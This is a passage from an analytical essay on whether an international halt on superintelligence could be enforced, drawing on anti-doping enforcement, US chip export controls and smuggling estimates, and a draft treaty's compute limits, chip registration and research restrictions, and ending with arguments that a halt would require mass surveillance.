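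Russia's doping scheme was defection by a government, like the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had faced no inspectors, whereas Russia had accepted inspection and then corrupted the national bodies that carried it out. WADA relied on an accredited laboratory in Moscow to report Russian athletes' test results honestly, so Russia could hide its violations by controlling the laboratory. Any international halt in which states inspect themselves has the same weakness. Insiders and journalists exposed the scheme, as defectors had exposed Biopreparat.

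The penalties were substantial but uneven. The athletics federation suspended Russia from 2015 to 2023. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes of violations in Sochi because there was too little evidence against them individually, and in 2020 it halved a four-year ban on Russian teams. Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, told Congress that WADA had hoped to "pacify Russia" and made excuses for not uncovering the programme earlier (Tygart (2024)). Tygart has long opposed WADA's leadership, so this is one side of a dispute, but he is right that whistleblowers had to do much of WADA's work.

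For a few years Russia won medals that might otherwise have gone to athletes from more compliant countries. This supports the claim that restraint helps less democratic states, although the advantage lasted only until the doping was exposed and mainly brought medals and prestige. Lifting the ban might not have removed the advantage, because a government willing to organise doping in secret could also press its athletes to take more of a legal drug than their rivals would accept.

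### What a court was willing to allow

The duty to report one's whereabouts is the harshest part of the ban for athletes who have done nothing wrong. French players' unions and professional athletes challenged it in FNASS and Others v. France under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and the home. The European Court of Human Rights (2018) found no violation.

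The court accepted that having to report one's location every day was "particularly intrusive" but held that the public interest justified it (Van de Graaf 2018). According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Athletes against doping control*, the judges gave particular weight to the need for the rule. They thought that relaxing it would increase the dangers of doping to the health of professionals and the amateurs who imitate them.

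The judgment is evidence against the strongest form of the claim about repression, since a court charged with protecting individual rights accepted fairly severe surveillance as part of a ban. But the duty served one narrow purpose and applied only to a selected group of professionals, who got something in return from their sport. An athlete can also escape it by retiring, although that means giving up a profession. The judgment therefore does not show that the court would accept similar monitoring of everyone who owns a computer or works in a laboratory.

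The rule can also lead to a ban without any proof of drug use. The American sprinter Fred Kerley, the 2022 world champion over 100 metres, was serving a two-year ban for whereabouts failures when he entered a competition that had no such rule, according to Dziennik.pl's *Rekord świata pobity podczas "igrzysk na dopingu". Grek zarobił 1 mln dolarów*.

### The Enhanced Games

That competition was the Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. The Australian businessman Aron D'Souza and Maximilian Martin founded it in 2023, with Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr. among the investors. D'Souza calls anti-doping hypocritical and says that 99% of athletes dope, which is far above the highest survey estimate. Athletes could use any performance-enhancing substance that the FDA had approved, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026). Each winner received $250,000, with a $1 million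 bonus for beating certain world records. The company hopes to earn most of its money from an online pharmacy that sells enhancers under medical supervision.

The organisers said that 38 of the 42 athletes had taken drugs for eight weeks under medical supervision, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Premiere der Enhanced Games*. They said 91% had received testosterone and 79% growth hormone, but did not disclose exactly what each athlete had taken.

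Only one athlete beat a world record. Kristian Gkolomeev of Greece swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against an official record of 20.88. He also had the advantage of a type of swimsuit that ordinary competitions have banned since 2010. Kerley had predicted that Usain Bolt's 100 metres record of 9.58 seconds would fall, but he won the race in 9.97, slower than his best of 9.76. His time would have placed him last in the 2024 Olympic final. Mata (2026), in *Enhanced Games 2026*, notes that Tristan Evelyn's winning time in the women's race would have eliminated her in the heats of the 2025 world championships. The organisers counted 14 personal bests, all by swimmers and weightlifters.

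These results are weak evidence of how well the drugs work. Kerley, Evelyn and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong all won events and said they had taken none. Many of the best athletes stayed away, and there was no comparison group that trained in the same way without drugs. The Games were an even weaker test of safety. Even if none of the 38 had suffered serious harm, the true risk could still be nearly 8% at the usual 95% confidence level, and some effects of these drugs take years to appear.

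WADA called the Enhanced Games "immoral and dangerous". Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, said that nobody in athletics took them seriously. The Australian Olympic champion Ariarne Titmus joked that the swimmers might as well have worn fins (Frodyma, 2026, *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games*). Some athletes were more interested. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid* (Stewart, 2026), Armstrong said that eight members of the national team, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, had asked him how to enter the next Games. They may have wanted the money more than the drugs, since Armstrong had shown that they could earn it without doping.

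### Whether open use would be safer

The argument for legal doping is that hidden use is more dangerous than open use. A person who buys a drug illegally can't be sure what it contains and may be afraid to tell a doctor about side effects. In 2004 the philosopher Julian Savulescu and two colleagues proposed that sport should permit drugs that are safe enough and test athletes' health instead of testing for every banned substance. This argument is serious if a third or more of elite athletes already dope, because the ban then makes doping riskier for them without stopping it.

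The usual reply is that if drugs were permitted, every athlete would be under pressure to take them. Suppose two equally good sprinters compete for $250,000. If only one takes a drug, that sprinter's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, which is worth $50,000 in expected prize money. If the rival has already taken it, taking it too raises the chance from 30% to 50%, which is also worth $50,000. Each will take the drug if avoiding the health risk seems worth less than $50,000 to them. If both take it, each still has a 50% chance of winning but also bears the health risk. Even if a ban catches only a few athletes, the threat of losing a career can reduce the number who take drugs.

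Medical supervision makes the drug safer for each user, but it also gives athletes less reason to refuse it. Legalisation therefore helps athletes overall only if it reduces total harm, which is the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each. Suppose that legalisation raised the share of elite athletes who dope to 90%. If the share today is 43.6%, supervision would have to cut the harm per user by a little more than half to leave athletes better off overall. If it is 14.1%, the harm per user would have to fall by about 84%. Whether legalisation would help depends on which survey estimates are right, and the case for it is weak on the lower ones.

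Supervision also depends on the doctor's independence. From 1974 East Germany ran a secret state programme in which doctors and coaches gave steroids to thousands of athletes, many of them minors who did not know what the pills were. The doctors served a government that wanted medals, and many of the athletes later suffered lasting damage. Open use would let outsiders see more, but a company that sells enhancers and employs the doctors who supervise them also has a conflict of interest.

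Legalisation would not end enforcement either, because sport would still need safety limits and an athlete could gain by exceeding them. Some limits would be easier to check than the present list. For example, a laboratory can directly measure whether an athlete's blood exceeds a maximum thickness. Other limits would require surprise tests and whereabouts reports much like those the French athletes challenged.

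## US export controls on advanced AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to hold back AI in China. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. This makes chips easier to restrict than doping, where an athlete can break the ban with a small amount of a cheap and common drug. The controls are the largest attempt so far to ration the computing power that a halt on superintelligence would have to limit, though they leave American companies free to build what they like.

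### Few makers and large power bills

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the others used outside China. Almost all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), for their most advanced chips. TSMC buys its most important machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography equipment. These machines, which ASML spent about two decades developing, use light of a very short wavelength to print finer circuits on silicon than older machines can print in one pass.

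The chips are also hard to hide once they are running. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is enough for tens of thousands of homes, and an electricity company would notice it.

Far fewer actors can therefore develop frontier AI than can edit genes, at least while training takes so much hardware. Controlling chips restricts only hardware, though. Researchers publish their algorithms, and anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it.

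The US government controls only part of the supply chain. It licenses exports by Nvidia and AMD, and it claims authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology. But it needed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Netherlands had licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018, then let the licence lapse after American pressure, and that ASML never shipped the machine.

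### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover those too. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but read data from memory faster, which made it useful for running trained models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

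The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The government's share was 25% of the revenue. A later rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

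Almost no H200s reached China at first. In February, a US official said Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that another official still called exports "minimal" in July. China began to admit some of the chips in August under case-by-case import licences. Each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

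In the three months to late October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips. It then stopped shipping them and has not publicly explained why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, which was generally legal. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences for chip exports to much of the world. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and did not replace it until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to overseas data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

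The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It also covers data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and numerical precision (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*), which about 760 H100s would reach. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

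### How many chips reached China illegally

The best-known early estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think-tank in Washington. It puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, though the plausible range is 1% to 40%. CNAS extrapolated the estimate from known cases.

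Epoch AI later estimated the total through the end of 2025. It measured computing power in H100-equivalents, because a newer chip can do the work of two or more H100s. The table also includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
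| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch also made a separate calculation. It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted the total for error, and then scaled it up for undetected cases. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch assumes a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

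Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. In one, US prosecutors indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, but Epoch infers from its wording that prosecutors believe at least half of the diverted chips went there. The charges were unproven when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

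The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reporters found that it had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could count in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and no court has convicted it, but the US government restricted its access to American technology from 23 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *'Not to Stab Each Other'*). Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, but he accepted that others had smuggled Nvidia chips into China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A congressman quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) said Huang had previously denied this.

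The other cases are much smaller. In 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million. The Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty the same year, and prosecutors in that case believed 1,776 H100s had reached China. Those chips account for less than 1% of the computing power on Epoch's list, so the estimates are based mostly on claims that no court has tested.

Governments might still have been able to stop more of the trade. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls had a total budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote, and about $55 million of it went to enforcing export controls of every kind. Smugglers probably made more than twice that sum from just three reported deals. Smuggling on this scale supports the claim that a halt is difficult, but because enforcement was so light, it is weak evidence of what a determined effort could achieve.

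Legal sales could have supplied China with more computing power than smuggling did. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports to China of nearly 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million requested. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips had more total computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in two years.

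### A slower rival

Epoch's figures imply that China had almost two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 9% of the world's total. Smuggling had increased its stock by roughly half. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

A rough formula shows how a shortage of chips turns into a delay. If the leader has k times as much computing power as a rival, and the rival's stock doubles every d months, then

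delay = d × log₂ k

where the delay is the time until the rival has as much computing power as the leader has today. A rival with an eighth of the leader's stock needs three doublings, which take three years if each takes a year. On the same assumption, the smuggled chips were worth seven or eight months to China. The delay can be long, but it is always finite as long as the rival's stock keeps growing. Export controls can slow a rival in this way, but to stop one they would have to prevent that growth altogether.

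China's models are closer to the American frontier than the formula suggests. In January 2026 Epoch compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and found that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Newer models may have changed the gap since then, and training for benchmarks can inflate scores, but a lag of three years would be hard to reconcile with these results.

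Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, reported that the final training run for its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the whole project took more. The run used H800s, slower Nvidia chips that were legal to export to China until October 2023. Meta reported about 31 million hours on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 matched or beat that model on many tests. DeepSeek saved much of the computing by activating only about a twentieth of the network for each word or word fragment.

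The shortage may have encouraged this efficiency, but it was still a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips.

Chinese chipmakers have grown too. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic chips would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The US and Chinese governments have both been excluding American chips from that market, so the domestic share could rise even if Chinese output grew slowly. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, has to make advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and wastes more silicon. Few leading developers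 had switched to Chinese chips by early 2025. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable Chinese models with known hardware were trained on them.

The Asia Society argues that American restrictions accelerated Chinese investment and may have cost US companies revenue that would have paid for research. The first claim is plausible, although Beijing had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal years before 2022. The second is harder to see in Nvidia's accounts, where $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter made up only about 2.2% of data-centre revenue. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that an open Chinese market would be worth far more, but Washington cannot restore it alone while Beijing limits imports.

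### An order against two finished models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer on 12 June but kept its other models available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

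Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic had lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it to far fewer customers. According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way around a safeguard in Fable 5 and could use the model to find weaknesses in software. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

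The order took effect very quickly compared with the chip controls. Customers used the models over the internet, so one company could cut them all off at once and there was nothing to smuggle. The same order would have been useless against a model whose developer had published its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, because copies would already have been running on other people's computers. The order also restricted only who could use these two models and did not forbid Anthropic to train a better one.

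The order also burdened individuals more directly than chip licensing does. It singled out people by nationality, including lawful residents, and then deprived American customers of the models as well. This falls far short of the surveillance that critics of a halt predict, but it shows that officials may choose the fastest control available, even when it affects many people who pose no danger.

### One country's chokepoint and a shared halt

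A government that controls a chokepoint alone can also sell access to it. After months of lobbying by Nvidia, the administration accepted a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales. In early 2026 it shared its proposed conditions for those sales with Nvidia, which then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two likely buyers. This account comes from a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's chief lawyer, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Nobody has established whether the administration adopted any of the edits.

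Two bills in Congress would make it harder for the president to trade away the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Tracking would monitor chips and the companies that own them, which is much less intrusive than monitoring the public. But neither bill would remove the target country's incentive to evade the controls.

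Export controls would be easier to enforce under a multinational halt that included China. Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is currently legal within China, as Epoch AI notes, so the country best placed to stop the trade has no reason to. If the Chinese government had agreed to a halt and feared what others might build, it could send police and customs officers after the sellers. Other countries would have less reason to resent the rules, because the same limits would apply to American laboratories. A treaty might also require owners to register their chips, and the United States would then have to admit inspectors to its own data centres.

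A shared halt would also need to be much tighter than export controls. Export controls still partly succeed when smuggling supplies a third of a rival's computing power, because the rival remains behind. Epoch compares its median estimate of smuggled computing power with what xAI, a leading American laboratory, owned at the time. If the same smuggled amount reached a single hidden project during a halt, it could support a frontier laboratory. Concentrating the chips this way would be difficult, since smuggled chips have gone to many buyers, but the halt would have to prevent it every year.

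China's growing chip industry makes a halt on AI development harder to verify. Inspectors can count exported Nvidia chips partly from the sales records of a few companies outside China, but for chips that SMIC makes and Huawei sells in China, they would need Chinese records and access to Chinese factories. Export controls have delayed China's AI developers, but to the extent that they have also sped up the growth of its chip industry, they have made a later halt more dependent on Beijing's cooperation.

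## A draft treaty against superintelligence and the surveillance it would need

A halt on superintelligence would have to bind both the United States and China, which no export control can do. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Governments would stop all work towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The researchers admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and that signing would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, burdening industry, risking leaks of secrets and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They think racing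 ahead is worse, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans work according to its purpose, which inspectors can't see. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by treating any AI development that exceeds their draft treaty's limits without permission as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

### Two governments in charge

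The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues start with these two because they lead in AI. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Nearly every other state would therefore have to join. They expect most to do so, partly under pressure from the two powers and partly because only members could own AI chips in large numbers. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, has an awkward diplomatic status, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

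A technical body under a director-general would run the system from day to day, and could tighten the main limits for thirty days in an emergency. The whole Council would have to agree to keep the tighter limits for longer. It would also have to agree to any amendment, which would then bind every member. A country without a seat on the Council could recommend changes but not vote on them.

The need for consensus is a serious weakness if the United States or China is suspected of cheating. A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would then have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto a complaint about its biological weapons. Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards for such cases.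 American and Chinese intelligence services would receive everything the technical body knew, members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad.

### Limits on the size of training runs

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it. The treaty therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, which inspectors can calculate in advance. The compute thresholds are as follows.

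| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models, because published weights cannot be recalled, but they would not be allowed to modify them heavily. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because no one knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans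 for international AI agreements and found that four set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to submit all the code and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. So a university in Brazil might need permission from Washington and Beijing. The technical body could exempt some safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

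The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limits on training by making a large run impractically slow. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a real training run might use 40% of that speed. Sixteen of them together therefore manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate they take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues more generously assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic that doubles the chips' speed, and get 7.3 days and two years. On either calculation, the owner of a small cluster could easily exceed the lower threshold undetected but would need years to reach the upper one. The rule on older models is easier to break, because the same sixteen chips could put 10^23 FLOP of extra training into an existing model in about six months, or in about ten weeks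 on the more generous assumptions.

### Finding the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory above the limit and register the chips' location, type and serial numbers. The government would then update the register every 90 days. Owners could not move chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them over the internet.

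Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, which is feasible because few companies make them.

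Chips that are already hidden are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two. The table combines their description of facilities of different sizes with the time each would take to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above.

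| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 megawatts of power and a large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 megawatt and cooling units like a hospital's |
| 100 | 9½ months | 100 kilowatts, in a 12-metre container |

Satellites work well only for finding the largest data centres. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. They also cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. They could not rule out a deliberately concealed facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, they used only public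 evidence, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

A hidden project with 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty's main limit within a month, but that would not give it superintelligence. Many models above the limit already exist, and the same chips would need about eight years for a training run a hundred times larger. The limit is low enough to leave a margin before superintelligence, so a treaty could survive some small violations as long as that margin lasts.

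### Why the treaty also restricts research

The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a capability takes C FLOP today, then after t years it takes

C ÷ 3^t

Suppose that some capability takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty comes into force, and that research continues at this pace.

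| Years after the treaty starts | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 201 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

In a little over four years, a run that nobody has to report could produce what the treaty forbade at the start. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to find ever smaller facilities. Work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 after four years, and those would nearly fit in the container. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

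They therefore restrict research as well as hardware. If the restrictions slowed the fall in the computation needed to a factor of 1.2 a year, a hundredfold fall would take about 25 years instead of four. That rate is an illustration, since nobody knows how well a ban on AI research would work. Progress is also uneven. According to one study, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. And a completely different approach might need few chips from the start.

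Article VIII covers research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, spreading training across scattered computers, making AI chips more efficient and improving their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Applied work, such as research on medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

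A national agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations, with penalties set by national law. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

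The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for such secrecy. Under it, information about making nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb design, because thousands of people in private companies already know how to do it.

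### Countries that stay out, leave or join slowly

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent chips in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else, although members might withdraw that access too. The arrangement resembles nuclear trade, where a country gets access to civilian technology by accepting inspections.

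A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their rule might work against a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply. One option they mention is for the two powers to install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut down the chips there.

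Scher and colleagues would introduce all this in stages, as governments have usually done with arms control. The early steps would build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. Governments could already start to locate chips, set up a hotline between Washington and Beijing, share the sites of large data centres and develop chips whose computations others can verify. Developing good versions of these chips might take two to five years. Existing chips could also be registered in stages, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty.

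A slow start would let governments test the inspections before relying on them, but it would also give cheats time to hide chips. Models would improve in the meantime too. The treaty mainly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance research on superintelligence. Once models can do such research well, inspectors will have to monitor what people use them for, which is harder and much more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

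### The argument that a halt needs a police state

Bostrom made the most detailed case for extreme surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear explosion just by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have done it. If only one person in a million wanted to, the police would have to stop all 8,000 or so of them in time.

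For protection, Bostrom considers a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send recordings to computers that checked them for suspicious behaviour. If the computers found any, an official would look at the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse such a system. Kelsey Piper objected in Vox that it would do nothing about selective enforcement or laws against legitimate conduct.

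Fifteen years earlier, the AI researcher and transhumanist Ben Goertzel had reached a similar conclusion in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). He expected that advanced genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He thought voluntary renunciation was hopeless because most people want the benefits of each new step. In his view, safeguards could work only through "a worldwide police state with Big Brother watching everyone", and he doubted that even this would work, since rebels would develop countermeasures.

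Goertzel did see one way to make a halt work, which he called "AI Big Brother". People would build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves and give it the goal of keeping the world roughly as it is. It would analyse surveillance data to find anyone developing dangerous technology, and might even scan brains for thoughts about doing so. Goertzel disliked the idea, although he imagined that people might live very well under such an AI. He also expected that whoever built it would probably use it for their own ends. An obvious problem is that the AI would itself have to be more intelligent than humans, so somebody would have to build much of what the halt was supposed to prevent.

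The anarchist writer William Gillis put the claim most bluntly, in a speech that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2015) published. He said that nobody can control advanced technology "without an authoritarianism so complete it would make Hitler and Stalin salivate". To stop people from printing rifles or to control gene therapy, he argued, a state would need secret access to everyone's devices, a record of every machine that can make things, and constant surveillance of anyone who understands the technology. Unlike Vinge, he thought a state could still suppress the technology, because factories are not yet dispersed enough to escape control, but he warned that doing so would destroy nearly everything worthwhile about it.

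### What inspectors would have to watch

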